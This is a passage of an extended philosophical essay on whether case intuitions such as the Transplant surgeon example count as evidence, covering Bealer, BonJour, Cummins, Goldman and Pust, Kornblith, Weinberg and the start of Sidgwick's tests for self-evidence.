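The telepathy example shows that a lawlike link isn't sufficient, but the creature lacks more than a necessary link. Its guesses do not seem true to it, and from its own point of view it has no reason to believe them. A follower of Michael Huemer, who holds that seemings justify by default, can explain the example by the missing seemings, without modal reliabilism. The example would favour Bealer only if the telepathy produced real seemings, and the verdict in that case is much less obvious.

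Another difficulty is how to build the theory, which a course handout, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), poses as a dilemma. If any theory built from the outputs will do, the condition is hopeless, since a bad theory of good data can misclassify most of the data. If it has to be the right kind of theory, the theorist needs good reasoning and good intuitions to build it, so the definition assumes the merits of the faculties it was supposed to certify.

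### What it takes to understand a concept

Bealer argues that intuition has a necessary link with truth because we would not count people as fully understanding a concept unless their intuitions about it were right under good conditions.

Bealer imagines a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", in her journal. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and figures with many more sides, but has never asked herself whether triangles count. Suppose the word already stands for either the property of being a closed figure with straight sides or the property of being one with at least five sides. Eventually she considers triangles while thinking clearly. He thinks triangles will then seem to her to be multigons if the word stands for the first property, and not if it stands for the second. If that didn't happen, we would conclude that she had no definite concept or wasn't thinking clearly.

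Bealer starts with the analysis that a person fully understands a concept if and only if, necessarily, when she considers any test case involving it in very good cognitive conditions, the concept seems to her to apply exactly when it does. He finds four problems with this analysis and repairs them one at a time.

The first is circularity. A person may misjudge a test case because she misunderstands another concept in its description. Requiring her to understand that concept too would define understanding in terms of itself. Bealer instead compares all the natural ways of grasping a concept, including full, partial and mistaken understanding, and asks which general properties only full understanding has. Philosophers of mind similarly define belief and desire together, by how the two interact.

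A person may also not yet have the concepts she needs to consider the decisive case. Another diarist applies "chromic" to red, blue and purple but not to black or white, and has never seen grey. She can understand her own word but cannot ask whether grey is chromic. So the analysis has to allow her experience, concepts and intelligence to grow.

The third problem is that single intuitions go wrong even in good conditions, unless theory and argument correct them. Bealer therefore moves the requirement from intuitions to the theories people could build from them. On his account, a person settles with a priori stability that a proposition is true if she reaches a point at which her best intuition-based theory affirms it, and no further improvement in her intelligence, other cognitive conditions or concepts would reverse that judgement so long as she understood the proposition in the same way.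 A person fully understands a noncontingent proposition when she understands it in such a way that, necessarily, it is true if and only if she could settle with a priori stability that it is true.

This version has a correctness half (whatever she could settle is true) and a completeness half (whatever is true, she could settle). The fourth problem is that the completeness half is too strong. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think water is necessarily H₂O, yet no amount of reflection would reveal this. Bealer therefore weakens the requirement, so that the person need only be able to work out that a counterpart of the proposition could be true for people whose evidence was just like hers. But this makes the test too easy, since someone who knows that beeches and elms are two kinds of tree but can't tell them apart might pass it. So Bealer adds that full understanding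 can take in more and more true beliefs without turning into a different way of understanding, whereas a person who learned enough about beeches would improve on his original understanding.

In the final analysis, full understanding is understanding that is correct, complete in this weakened sense, and able to absorb truths. The last two changes matter little in ethics, because Bealer thinks that concepts such as knowledge and goodness, unlike the concept of water, do not depend on the hidden make-up of the thinker's surroundings. For these concepts, the weaker completeness condition implies the stronger one.

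### Single verdicts and whole theories

Neither modal reliabilism nor the analysis of understanding guarantees that any particular verdict is true. Modal reliabilism doesn't even guarantee that most verdicts are true. It requires only that a theory sort most of them correctly into true and false, which a theory could do even if most were false. Bealer's basic sources therefore need not be reliable in the ordinary sense. He does think our intuitions about elementary cases are reliable on the whole, because our own conditions come close to the good ones when the questions are simple enough.

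A theory can still be more reliable than the verdicts it is based on. If three independent verdicts on one question each have a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or just under 90 per cent. The improvement disappears if all three share a mistake. Bealer reports, for example, that before Kripke and Putnam just about everyone found it intuitive that puddles of water might have contained no hydrogen, an intuition he considers false.

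The conditions he has in mind may be beyond any individual. He supposes that human beings approach them only by working together, perhaps over generations, and he leaves open whether we will ever get close enough. He infers that no psychological experiment could refute the link between intuition and truth, since the subjects would never be in the right conditions. That protects the theory but makes it less useful to someone who is using the Transplant case now. She needs to know how near present moral thinking comes to those conditions, and she can't learn that from a necessary truth about thinkers who meet them.

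### How intuitions go wrong

Bealer's list of errors is more useful to her, since each kind calls for a different remedy.

Some errors come from not thinking hard enough. Most people accept at first that a village could have a barber who lives there and shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. But this barber would shave himself if and only if he did not, the same kind of contradiction that refutes naive comprehension. A minute's thought is enough to see that he could not exist.

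In other cases attention doesn't help until somebody draws a distinction. Galileo's paradox begins with the intuition that there cannot be as many odd numbers as natural numbers, because the odd numbers leave out half of them. But we can pair the natural numbers with the odd numbers, 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 5 and so on, with none left over on either side. The intuition confuses being only part of a collection with having fewer members than it. In finite collections, a part that leaves something out always does have fewer members than the whole.

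A third kind comes from misunderstanding a concept. Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. This seems possible to him, but his doctor has to tell him that arthritis affects only joints.

Finally, the description of the case may leave too much open, as Gettier's did by not ruling out a secretary with accurate information about the coins. Bealer adds that people respond to what a description suggests as well as to what it states. A reader of Transplant who is told that the young man refused may assume that his refusal is the point of the story, and give it more weight than if she had noticed it herself.

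Bealer came to think that confusion about the word "could" is not usually a further source of error. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. People say that they could have turned out to be two bodies, though many philosophers hold that a thing is necessarily identical with itself. Kripke thought that people misreport their intuition here. Bealer offers the simpler explanation that "could" sometimes means only that people with evidence just like ours might have been looking at two bodies. He suggests replacing "could" with "contingent", which isn't used that way. Somebody who says that the surgeon could turn out to be permitted to operate can ask herself whether she thinks the matter is contingent. If not, she is reporting her uncertainty, which doesn't conflict with the verdict that operating is necessarily wrong.

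### Temporary misunderstanding

Bealer focuses mostly on an error he thinks philosophers had overlooked. It arises when two able philosophers know the same facts but have contrary intuitions about a case. On Twin Earth, Putnam's imaginary planet, the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ, a compound other than H₂O. It seems to Putnam that XYZ is not water. Bealer supposes that XYZ would have seemed to be water to Rudolf Carnap. One of them is wrong, but it would be silly to say that either fails to understand the everyday concept of water.

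Bealer thinks that Carnap fully understands the concept but has suffered a temporary lapse caused by some of his theoretical beliefs. He compares Carnap to a patient whom a doctor rightly pronounces healthy despite a cold. Just as the patient's own body will cure the cold, Carnap could recover by further reflection, without learning anything new about chemistry. He could consider a planet where the stones that look like diamonds are cubic zirconia. Bealer doubts that Carnap would call those stones diamonds. Once Carnap saw that hidden composition mattered there, he could look for a principle that covered both cases, and his intuition about water would eventually change. Bealer calls this process dialectic.

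Bealer draws the idea from one of his classes. A student had the intuition that −3 is a prime number. He was also sure that a prime is divisible only by itself and one. But −3 is the product of 3 and −1 as well as of −3 and 1, so he decided it could not be prime. Then he saw that 3 is also the product of −1 and −3, so the same reasoning would rule out 3. He concluded, without anyone correcting him, that the definition must concern only the natural numbers. Bealer takes this as proof that the student had understood the concept all along.

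Algebraists who work with all the integers do count −3 as prime, using a definition that ignores factors of −1. So the student's first intuition fitted one concept that mathematicians use, and his reasoning led him to another. Dialectic may sometimes involve choosing between concepts, and someone who changes his verdict in this way need not have been wrong before.

A greater difficulty is that either side can say the other has the lapse. Bealer assumes that Carnap has it, but a follower of Carnap could say that Putnam's own theories had disturbed his intuition. Bealer's test is whose intuition changes as the cases accumulate, but he warns that the recovery may be long and hard, so a person whose intuition hasn't changed can always say that her opponent has yet to recover.

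Bealer thinks that this kind of error is especially common in ethics, and Transplant shows why it is hard to establish who has made it. A utilitarian can suggest that rules suited to ordinary hospitals have disturbed most people's grasp of rightness, while her critic can suggest that utilitarian theory has disturbed hers. Bealer advises trying cases without the suspected influence, such as rescues with no doctors in them, and seeing which of the two can systematize the results without dismissing many of them. Bealer also says that nobody may treat a philosophical conclusion as final until she has made sure that she has not suffered a lapse herself, a standard that few arguments from Transplant meet.

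### Whether the analysis supports our verdicts

Critics object that even if Bealer's account of understanding is true, it doesn't establish that philosophers can answer their central questions by reflecting on intuitions. It describes what someone who fully understood rightness could settle, but leaves open whether anyone does or could fully understand it. On whether anyone could, Bealer replies that it would be arbitrary to deny that some possible thinker fully understands such concepts. That may be so for addition or negation, but it is less clear for rightness, since people who have studied it for decades still disagree.

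The first doubt is more pressing. According to the handout, Bealer comes close to arguing that our intuitions about moral permissibility are evidence if they are reliable, and reliable if we fully understand permissibility. But to find out whether we understand it, we would have to check whether our intuitions are right. Also according to the handout, Bealer supports his analysis with intuitions about multigons and evidence, so he needs to understand those concepts already. A further doubt in the handout is whether the link that follows from understanding is the one modal reliabilism requires.

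Boghossian objects that explaining the accuracy of intuitions by the nature of understanding is like explaining why opium puts people to sleep by its power to do so. Bealer replies that a necessary connection needs a different kind of explanation from a contingent one, and that stating what a thing essentially is can be a good explanation of what it must do. The reply seems fair as far as it goes. But just as knowing that an accurate thermometer necessarily gives the right temperature does not help anyone decide whether the thermometer on her wall is accurate, Bealer's explanation does not help her decide whether her own intuitions are.

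Jaegwon Kim, David Sosa and Eleonora Orlando raised versions of the objection that someone could fully understand a concept and still have no intuition about a case. Bealer (1998), in *Concept Possession*, answered that intuitions multiply as intelligence grows, and that a person who still had no intuition, however intelligent she became, would not fully understand the concept. He asked what else could explain the lack of intuition. One possible explanation is that the question about the case has no answer. Many people find their verdict less clear in the version of Transplant in which the surgeon herself wounded the five, and a utilitarian or her critic might reasonably say that the concept of permissibility does not settle that case.

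### BonJour on apparent insight

BonJour relies less than Bealer on a theory of understanding and more on the individual verdict. He argues in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) that reason gives people direct insight into how things must be. His standard example is that nothing can be red and green all over at once. Someone who understands this sees that the two properties exclude each other. She doesn't need to inspect coloured objects, and looking up definitions wouldn't help.

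Earlier rationalists thought that such insight could not be wrong. *BonJour, Kant, and the A Priori* (Mosser 1999) explains that BonJour gave this up because people had claimed infallible insight into propositions that others later refuted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, fallible insight might justify someone in believing that every event has a cause, even if some events have none. So BonJour distinguishes rational insight, in which a person sees that something must be so, from apparent rational insight, in which it seems to her that she does. People can start only from apparent insight, because someone whose insight is mistaken cannot tell at the time.

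BonJour holds that apparent insight is enough to justify belief, though that justification can be defeated. His view resembles Huemer's, on which seemings justify belief by default, but it covers only claims that appear necessary to someone who has understood them. Many reactions to Transplant may not meet this condition. A reader can recoil from the surgeon without seeing that operating must be wrong. She can check whether she sees this by asking if some detail the description leaves out might change her mind.

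Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, asks why insight needs no further reason to support it. He distinguishes a basic reason, which in fact makes a belief likely to be true, from a meta-reason, which is a reason to think that the basic reason does so. BonJour had demanded a meta-reason from empiricists such as W. V. O. Quine, who think that a belief is justified by its place in a simple and coherent system. BonJour asked what reason there is to think that simpler systems are more likely to be true. In turn, Casullo asks BonJour for a meta-reason to trust insight. If BonJour argues from reason that apparent insights are likely to be true, he relies on the insights in question. If he argues from experience, the justification no longer comes from reason alone.

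BonJour replies that the demand begs the question. He thinks apparent insight is already an excellent reason, and that anyone who insists on another before accepting it is refusing "to take rational insight seriously". Casullo answers that the empiricist can say the same about coherence. This seems right, and it undermines BonJour's argument that rationalism does better than empiricism on this point. It leaves both sides with a starting point they can't defend to someone who doubts it, but it does not show that apparent insight fails to justify.

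Casullo also finds BonJour's account of rational insight itself incomplete. BonJour suggests that a thought about triangles has triangularity as a component of its own nature, so the thinker needs no quasi-perceptual contact with the property. Casullo objects that this explains at most how a thought can be about triangular things, whereas the rationalist needs it to be about triangularity itself. When critics ask what rational insight is, BonJour compares it with consciousness, which nobody abandons just because it is still unexplained. This is a reasonable defence of using the notion. But scientists help explain consciousness, and if they similarly help explain insight, philosophy is less independent of science than rationalists usually claim.

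### Correcting an insight

BonJour describes two ways of correcting a mistaken insight. A person can reflect again on the state or process that led to the belief, perhaps finding that she was tired or had confused two claims. Or she can check whether the belief coheres with other beliefs she holds on the same kind of ground.

The second way needs rules about what coheres with what. Suppose a reader finds three claims compelling: the surgeon may not operate, the right act is always the one that maximizes well-being, and operating would maximize well-being. The claims are inconsistent, so she should give one up. But she could keep all three by giving up the rule that inconsistent claims cannot all be true. BonJour rules this out by holding that the basic principles of coherence must start with stronger justification than the claims they are used to assess. That justification also comes from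 insight, so coherence can correct particular insights but cannot replace insight as a source of support.

Casullo replies that the reader could also revise her belief that the rule is better justified than the three claims. Any argument against this revision would appeal to another belief of the same kind, which she could revise in turn. Rationalists can stop the regress by treating such beliefs as basic, but then empiricists can too. The regress poses little threat to someone working on Transplant, because nobody in that dispute proposes to give up consistency. Her practical difficulty is that BonJour's rule protects only the principles of coherence, so she can't use it to work out which of the three claims is weakest.

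### What to do with a verdict one suspects

Suppose a reader suspects that her verdict on Transplant comes from horror at the operation and not from anything about right and wrong. On BonJour's account, the verdict is justified if it appears to her, on reflection, that operating must be wrong. She should therefore reconsider the case without the blood and the scalpel, say with a surgeon who takes the organs by pressing a button. If it still seems to her that operating must be wrong, the verdict keeps its support, unless it conflicts with something better supported. If the verdict came only from horror, she never had an insight to correct.

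Bealer would have her do much the same, using his inventory as a checklist, but he would put less weight on the result. A verdict that survives her scrutiny may still belong to the minority that a better theory would reject, and one she can't defend may turn out to fit that theory well. So she should keep the verdict among her data and go on to other cases and other people's arguments. A philosopher who needs a justified verdict now will prefer BonJour's view, which allows her one. Bealer's view better fits the history of cases like Thomson's bystander, which Thomson changed her mind about only after more than twenty years of other people's cases.

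Both methods correct intuitions with further intuitions. This works when the mistakes are scattered, because the sound verdicts outnumber the bad ones and expose them. But if horror at killing by hand had distorted every verdict about killing in the same direction, the verdicts would agree with one another and survive reflection, and a careful person could follow either philosopher's advice fully without finding the error.

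## Verdicts as evidence about our concepts: Goldman, and the demand for calibration

If the same distortion affects every verdict about killing, comparing the verdicts with one another will not reveal it. So someone who argues from Transplant has to decide whether she needs an independent check, and what to do if there isn't one. Naturalists, who want philosophy to hold its evidence to scientific standards, usually ask for such a check. Robert Cummins thinks intuition could pass one only if we no longer needed intuition. Alvin Goldman thinks verdicts can be respectable evidence, provided they are evidence about the thinker's own concept of wrongness.

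### Cummins's dilemma

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, begins by comparing philosophy with science. Scientists build a theory to fit their observations. When an observation doesn't fit, they may dismiss it as noise, but if they can't plausibly do that, they change the theory. Philosophers treat intuitions in much the same way. But scientists can calibrate their instruments by checking them against an independent way of finding out the same facts. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the right response was to point it at objects of known size, shape, distance and colour and see what distortions it introduced.

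Irikefe (2024), in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, lists the conditions Cummins sets for a similar check on intuition. The check needs an answer key for the subject the intuitions are about. The key can't come from the intuitions under test or from any other source that needs calibrating, which rules out experts' intuitions. It also can't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, since the test would then be pointless.

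To calibrate moral intuition, we would need a list of acts that some other method had sorted into right and wrong. Nobody can see or measure whether the surgeon may operate. Cummins thinks that only a fully worked-out theory, accepted for merits such as simplicity and fertility, could supply the answers. But someone who had such a theory could work out from it what the surgeon may do, and would have no use for her intuition. Someone without one couldn't calibrate her intuition and so shouldn't trust it. Cummins adds that intuitions most plausibly come from tacit theories that are probably inaccurate. So a utilitarian can always attribute her critic's verdict to an inaccurate tacit theory, and the critic has no way to rule this out.

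The claim that a calibrated intuition would be useless is the weaker part of the argument. A thermometer maker can mark the mercury's level in melting ice and in boiling water, and trust the readings in between, without already knowing the temperature of everything she will measure. Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues call this extrapolative calibration in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012). It requires correct answers for part of the subject, and a theory of the instrument that explains why success there should carry over to the rest. For the thermometer, the theory is that mercury expands almost evenly as it warms. Galileo had to extrapolate too. Edouard Machery points out that Galileo could test the telescope on towers but not on lunar craters, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this limitation.

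Weinberg and colleagues think that nobody can yet calibrate philosophers' intuitions in this way, though it may become possible. Everyday judgements, such as that a certain act was cruel, might supply the partial key. But they think we lack a theory that explains why people who judge everyday cases well should also judge philosophers' cases well. Irikefe answers that people use the same abilities for both. He limits the extrapolation to mundane cases, which could easily occur given how the world is now. Winning a national lottery is mundane, however improbable, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. An example that isn't mundane is Alvin Plantinga's, in which rays from outer space give a man a brain lesion that makes him believe he has a brain lesion. Irikefe adds that experiments can still show that a mundane case is misleading.

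Gettier's job applicants are ordinary, but Transplant is harder to classify. Surgeons and matching organs exist, though a real surgeon would hardly ever have very good reason to believe that a killing would stay secret and that all five patients would recover. Without those stipulations, a utilitarian can condemn the operation too, and the case is not a counterexample to her theory. So the details that make Transplant a counterexample also move it towards the edge of the range in which Irikefe would trust the verdict. A critic who accepts his restriction would do better with a more ordinary case, such as one in which somebody could do slightly more good by secretly breaking a private promise to a dying friend.

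### Whether perception and memory would pass

Irikefe's main objection to Cummins is that eyesight would fail his test as well. An eye specialist checks a patient's sight with a chart, but she knows what is on the chart by looking at it. If a colleague has tested the specialist's eyes, the same question arises about the colleague. Memory would fail too. Someone can check her recollection of a meeting against her diary, but she relies on memory to know that the diary is hers and that she fills it in on the day. Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, similarly doubts that scepticism about intuition is any more reasonable than scepticism about our other faculties. Cummins therefore can't apply his conditions to every source unless we give up sight and memory.

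Brian Weatherson points out that perception divides into several senses, which can check one another, whereas it is hard to see how to divide intuition that way. Irikefe replies that touch is as uncalibrated as sight, so checking one against the other is like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to calibrate a platinum one. This reply seems too quick. If two untested thermometers of different construction keep agreeing as the weather changes, the likely explanation is that both respond to temperature. Similarly, suppose someone identifies objects by sight and then by touch, choosing among ten shapes each time. If the answers from either sense were random guesses, the two would agree about one time in ten. If they agree nineteen times out of twenty, we can reasonably rule out guessing, even though nobody had tested either sense beforehand. Such agreement doesn't rule out a demon that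 deceives both senses at once, but it does rule out many ordinary errors.

Case verdicts mostly lack this kind of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people do not use their senses to discern whether a hypothetical act is right. Shelly Kagan describes a further difference, summarised in *Motivating the Problem* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout. We trust observation partly because we can fit most observations into an attractive theory of the physical world. A moral theory that did the same for case verdicts would have to sort them into patterns and also explain how morality could have the features they ascribe to it. Kagan doubts that any plausible theory can do this for most of them. So the example of perception shows that Cummins asked for too much, but perception has kinds of support that verdicts on surgeons have not been shown to have.

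### What Goldman and Pust require

Goldman and Joel Pust ask for less than Cummins. In *Philosophical Theory and Intuitional Evidence* (1998), they don't require us to calibrate a source before relying on it. They ask what an intuition would have to be about for us to expect a link between having it and its being true.

Their central notion is a basic evidential source. A type of mental state is such a source if being in a state of that type, in favourable circumstances, is prima facie evidence that its content is true. According to the Harvard handout, they set this condition:

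States of a given type are a basic source of evidence only if, in circumstances favourable to that type, they reliably indicate that their contents, or closely related contents, are true.

Basic sources usually have two further features. The state depends on the fact, so it would have been different had the fact been different, and a distinctive causal route leads from the fact to the state. When a woman sees a red tomato in daylight, it would not have looked red if it had been green, and light carries the effect from the tomato to her eyes. Goldman and Pust do not require these features, but they think that if we know or suspect the features are missing, we have grounds to doubt that the state reliably indicates anything. Bealer also calls intuition a basic source, but he thinks its link with truth is necessary, whereas Goldman and Pust look for a link that a psychologist could trace.

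Suppose a reader judges that Smith does not know who will get the job. Her judgement might be about a Platonic form of knowledge, an abstract object outside space and time that makes every case of knowledge what it is. Such an object has no effects, so it is unclear how it could have influenced her. If she is instead judging what holds in every possible situation, the problem is similar, because situations that never occur don't influence anyone. Nor does it help to say that her judgement is about a concept in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, because a Fregean concept is an abstract way of thinking about something that many people can grasp but that is not itself in anybody's mind.

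Natural kinds, such as gold and water, look more promising because they do have effects, but people handled gold for thousands of years without acquiring reliable intuitions about what makes something gold. Goldman (2007), in *Philosophical intuitions*, adds that philosophers give imaginary examples the same weight as real ones, while scientists build expensive equipment to examine real things. If both were studying natural kinds, philosophers would have to be deluded or have a magical shortcut, and he believes neither.

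Goldman and Pust conclude that the reader's judgement is evidence about her own psychological concept of knowledge, the mental structure that she uses to sort cases. Her verdict indicates that Smith's case doesn't satisfy the concept she expresses with "knows", because that concept helps to produce the verdict, and a different concept would have tended to produce a different one. Her verdict might also be evidence about a psychological concept that many people share, but only so far as her own concept resembles theirs.

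One worry in the handout is that looking for causal routes is unfair to whole subjects. No signal reaches us from arithmetical facts, yet careful people multiply correctly. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, describe a related objection that Pust himself later raised against Goldman's attack on metaphysics. Pust reads the attack as assuming that, apart from facts about her own judgements, a person is justified in believing only what helps to explain why she makes those judgements. But this principle is about what people ought to believe, and its truth hardly explains why anyone accepts it, so by its own standard nobody would be justified in believing it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think that a sceptic may accept the principle for the sake of argument, but Goldman needs one he can endorse, because he wants to keep intuitions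 as evidence.

### Mistakes about one's own concept, and whose verdicts to collect

A verdict can be wrong even if it is only about the thinker's own concept, because people do not always judge in favourable circumstances. A reader of Transplant may forget that the young man refused, and her answer then shows how she would classify a different story. She may also remember the details and still misapply her concept, just as a fluent speaker sometimes utters a sentence that she would at once recognise as ungrammatical. Rereading the case and judging it again another day should catch many of these mistakes.

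Contamination by theory is harder to detect. A utilitarian who says that the surgeon may operate could be reporting what utilitarianism implies, regardless of the concept of rightness she had before she became a utilitarian. If so, her answer cannot support the theory, just as a second copy of a newspaper cannot confirm the first. Likewise, a critic's reaction cannot support her theory of rights if it comes from that theory.

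On Goldman's view, good informants use the relevant words competently, read carefully and have no theory at stake. Moral philosophers often do have a theory at stake. Since a person's verdict bears directly only on her own concept, anyone who wants to describe a shared concept of wrongness has to ask many people, which is one reason experimental philosophers run surveys. Thomson had asked others about the surgeon case, but the people who discuss such cases with a moral philosopher may not be typical.

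Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, gives nearly the opposite advice about theory. He agrees that nobody should rely much on a verdict that she alone holds, since she is more likely to have been misled than everyone else. But he denies that untutored verdicts are the purest. Beginning rock collectors already have beliefs about which features matter, for example that hardness does and size doesn't, and their agreement may show only that they share those beliefs. An experienced collector with an accurate theory classifies rocks better than they do. Kornblith therefore thinks we should replace a bad theory with a better one rather than try to judge without theory.

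The two recommendations differ because Goldman and Kornblith want evidence of different things. Learning a theory makes a person's verdicts worse evidence of the concept she had before, but it may make them better evidence of what knowledge or wrongness is. So it helps to settle what the verdicts on Transplant are meant to be evidence of before choosing whom to ask.

### The price of a traceable link

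The Harvard handout asks why anyone should care what her personal concept of knowledge or the good is. The more important question seems to be which concept she ought to have. Appealing to personal concepts also raises a problem about disagreement. A utilitarian says that the surgeon may operate, and her critic denies it. If each is only reporting her own concept, both can be right, just as one person can truthfully say "I am hungry" while another truthfully says "I am not".

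Fedyk (2009) suggests that an intuition is about features of the case, though it can also be evidence about concepts. On this view, the verdict on Transplant is about the surgeon, so a utilitarian who denies it contradicts her critic. Goldman and Pust's condition allows the verdict to be evidence about the critic's concept of wrongness, because the condition can be met by a reliable link to a closely related claim, here that operating falls under that concept. But the verdict then supports only this related claim. To reach a conclusion about the surgeon, the critic must also assume that her concept sorts acts correctly.

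The premise is harmless for some concepts. If a man's concept of a bachelor excludes married men, there is no deeper fact about bachelors for him to miss. The premise is harder to accept for wrongness. If the utilitarian and her critic discovered that they used "wrong" for different things, they would keep arguing, because they would still disagree about whether the surgeon should cut the young man open.

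Suppose instead that the two share a concept. Then one of them must have misread the case, made a slip, or drawn her verdict from her theory. So they really disagree, and they have some idea how to settle it. But settling it would teach them only what their shared concept implies. If everyone in a society used a concept of justice on which slaves had no claims, their verdicts might be perfectly reliable evidence about that concept and badly wrong about justice.

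Earlenbaugh and Molyneux object that concepts are not what many philosophers are trying to study. Theists do not think God's existence depends on how people apply the concept of God, and the metaphysician Theodore Sider says he wants to know what the world is really like. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux agree with Goldman that no known mechanism connects intuition with such matters. Since they also reject his proposal to study concepts instead, they conclude that intuitions are not evidence. They take intuitions to be inclinations to believe, which make an argument persuasive whether or not they have any connection with the facts. On this view, such an inclination may explain why Transplant has convinced so many people, but it is no reason to think they are right.

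Kornblith keeps the original subject and thinks that concepts are a distraction from it. He compares the philosopher to a rock collector who gathers clear samples of an interesting stone and looks for what they have in common. Her idea of the stone may be incomplete or mistaken, but the samples determine what she is studying. Goldman had argued that epistemologists must first describe our everyday notions, or they would not know what to criticise. Kornblith answers that chemists did not have to begin with a thorough account of folk chemistry. He also thinks that intuitions slowly change in response to discoveries. Descartes thought that knowledge required certainty, but few people now find this intuitive. Kornblith thinks this is because the sciences have continued to succeed without certainty.

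Kornblith's account suits stones better than wrongness. Harvard's *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), another handout from the seminar, sets out his view that the properties that make up a natural kind help to maintain one another, as temperature and salt levels do in a living body. It raises the question of whether being a belief, being true and being reliably produced really do this for knowledge. Ethics adds a further difficulty. A collector can scratch, weigh and heat her stones, but someone who has gathered clear examples of wrongdoing has no such test for whether the surgeon's operation belongs among them. She can only compare it with the other examples and judge. Goldman links her verdict to something that it may not have been meant to be about. Kornblith lets it be about wrongness but doesn't explain how she could test it.

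### Weinberg on detecting errors

In a 2007 paper, Jonathan Weinberg, who later helped develop extrapolative calibration, proposed a standard that does not require anyone to certify a source of evidence in advance. He calls a source hopeful to the extent that people can detect and correct its errors, and thinks we should not trust hopeless ones. Perrin examines that paper in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*.

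A source can be fairly reliable and still be hopeless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one source is right 90 times in 100 and nobody can tell which ten answers are wrong. Another is right only 80 times in 100, but checks expose 15 of its 20 errors and reject none of its correct answers. Of the 85 answers that remain, 80 are right, or about 94 per cent, so the second source is more reliable than the first after checking. The checks also give people who disagree a way to find out who is mistaken.

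One of Weinberg's four signs of hopefulness is external corroboration, as when touch confirms what someone sees. Verdicts on the surgeon do badly on this sign. Weinberg suspects there may be nothing outside philosophy to corroborate intuitions like these, though he makes exceptions for logic and mathematics, where different kinds of intuition regularly check one another.

Another sign is internal coherence, meaning that different people get the same answer from the source, and get it at different times. Thomson reported that everyone she asked agreed about the surgeon, which is some evidence of coherence. Weinberg relied on early surveys in which people from different cultures seemed to disagree about Gettier's cases, but Irikefe reports that later studies did not reproduce the result.

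Weinberg also asks whether we can tell when a source of evidence is near the limits of its range. Someone in a dark room, for example, knows that she can't see well. Philosophers have no standard way to report how tentative an intuition is, and no agreed point at which a case becomes too strange to judge. But many people notice that they are less sure about the version of Transplant in which the surgeon herself wounded the five, and a careful writer could record this instead of reporting only a yes or no.

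The remaining sign is theoretical illumination, an account of how the source works that explains when it fails. Optics and physiology provide this for eyesight, but nothing comparable exists for intuition. Goldman's theory makes a start by describing what produces a verdict and how misreading, slips and prior theory can spoil it. But those are failures to report one's concept accurately, and the theory doesn't explain how a person's concept of wrongness might itself be mistaken.

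Perrin argues that perception does no better than intuition on most of these signs. People's senses conflict too, since Lucy sees a fire engine as red while Jimmy, who is colour-blind, sees it as rusty brown. But this example helps Weinberg more than it hurts him, because we can establish that Jimmy is colour-blind. He confuses objects that other people sort consistently and that instruments can tell apart. Nobody has a similar test to show that the utilitarian or her critic is blind to wrongness. Perrin's stronger point is that people rightly trusted their eyes long before there was a science of vision. A good source can evidently lack theoretical illumination, at least if other checks make up for it.

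He also thinks that moral intuitions corroborate one another, as the intuition that arbitrary killing is wrong fits the intuition that persons matter. They do, but their agreement is weak evidence if they share a cause. Brown (2013), in *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, objects that Weinberg has not shown that his challenge applies only to philosophers' intuitions and not to a much wider range of judgements. This objection is serious in ethics, because few people would give up the verdict that a nurse may not steal from her patients, yet it has hardly more external corroboration than the verdict on the surgeon.

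Weinberg objects mainly to how philosophers use intuitions, so they can do something about it. Someone working on Transplant can write down her verdict and her confidence in it before she reads the arguments, then compare it with her verdict on the broken promise, which doesn't need such odd stipulations. She can also ask people who have no theory to defend. In *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy*, Weinberg argues that armchair precautions are not enough, and that philosophers need some methods from the sciences to find their own biases. He does not ask them to run an experiment before every appeal to intuition.

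## Screening verdicts before using them: Sidgwick's four tests and Rawls's considered judgements

Until someone finds an independent check on case verdicts, anyone who argues from them has to decide which ones to use. She could use them all and deal with conflicts as they arise, or first discard those she formed in conditions where people often make mistakes. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, wanted every moral premise to pass four tests. John Rawls, a twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, asked mainly that people form their judgements in good conditions. Sidgwick's tests are much stricter, and his own utilitarianism has as much trouble passing them as the Transplant verdict does.

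### Three kinds of intuitionism

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick distinguished three kinds of intuitionism, the view that people can know which acts are right without working out how much pleasure the acts will produce. The three kinds differ in how general the directly known truths are.

On the perceptional view, conscience judges each act by itself. Someone who trusts her conscience about the surgeon needs no rule about killing, and she would ignore any rule that conflicted with her conscience. She could still generalise from her verdicts, but the generalisations would have only theoretical interest.

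Sidgwick thought that few people are satisfied with this. They sometimes consider a case sincerely and have no clear insight into it. The same conduct looks right to them at one time and wrong at another, although they have learned nothing new about it. And people who seem equally competent contradict each other. So people turn to general rules, such as that one must keep promises. Dogmatic intuitionism holds that ordinary people already grasp these rules, and that the moralist only has to state them precisely and remove the conflicts. On this view, judging an act is like deciding in court which law it falls under.

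Even a perfected code of this kind seemed to Sidgwick an accidental collection of rules. He favoured philosophical intuitionism, whose proponents look for one or more principles that are more certain than the familiar rules and explain them.

Anyone who uses Transplant as a counterexample relies on a perceptional judgement, the kind Sidgwick trusted least. But his complaints about particular verdicts might also apply to rules and principles, and we need his tests to find out whether they do.

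### The four tests

Sidgwick designed the tests for claims that seem self-evident, which are claims that seem true to a person who understands them, without being inferred from anything else. He thought a claim that fully passed all four tests would be as certain as a claim can be, and that the premises of any serious argument should at least come close to passing them.

The clarity test requires a claim's terms to be clear and precise. It exposes claims that people accept only because each reads them differently. For example, an employer who pays by results and one who pays by need can both agree that wages should be fair.

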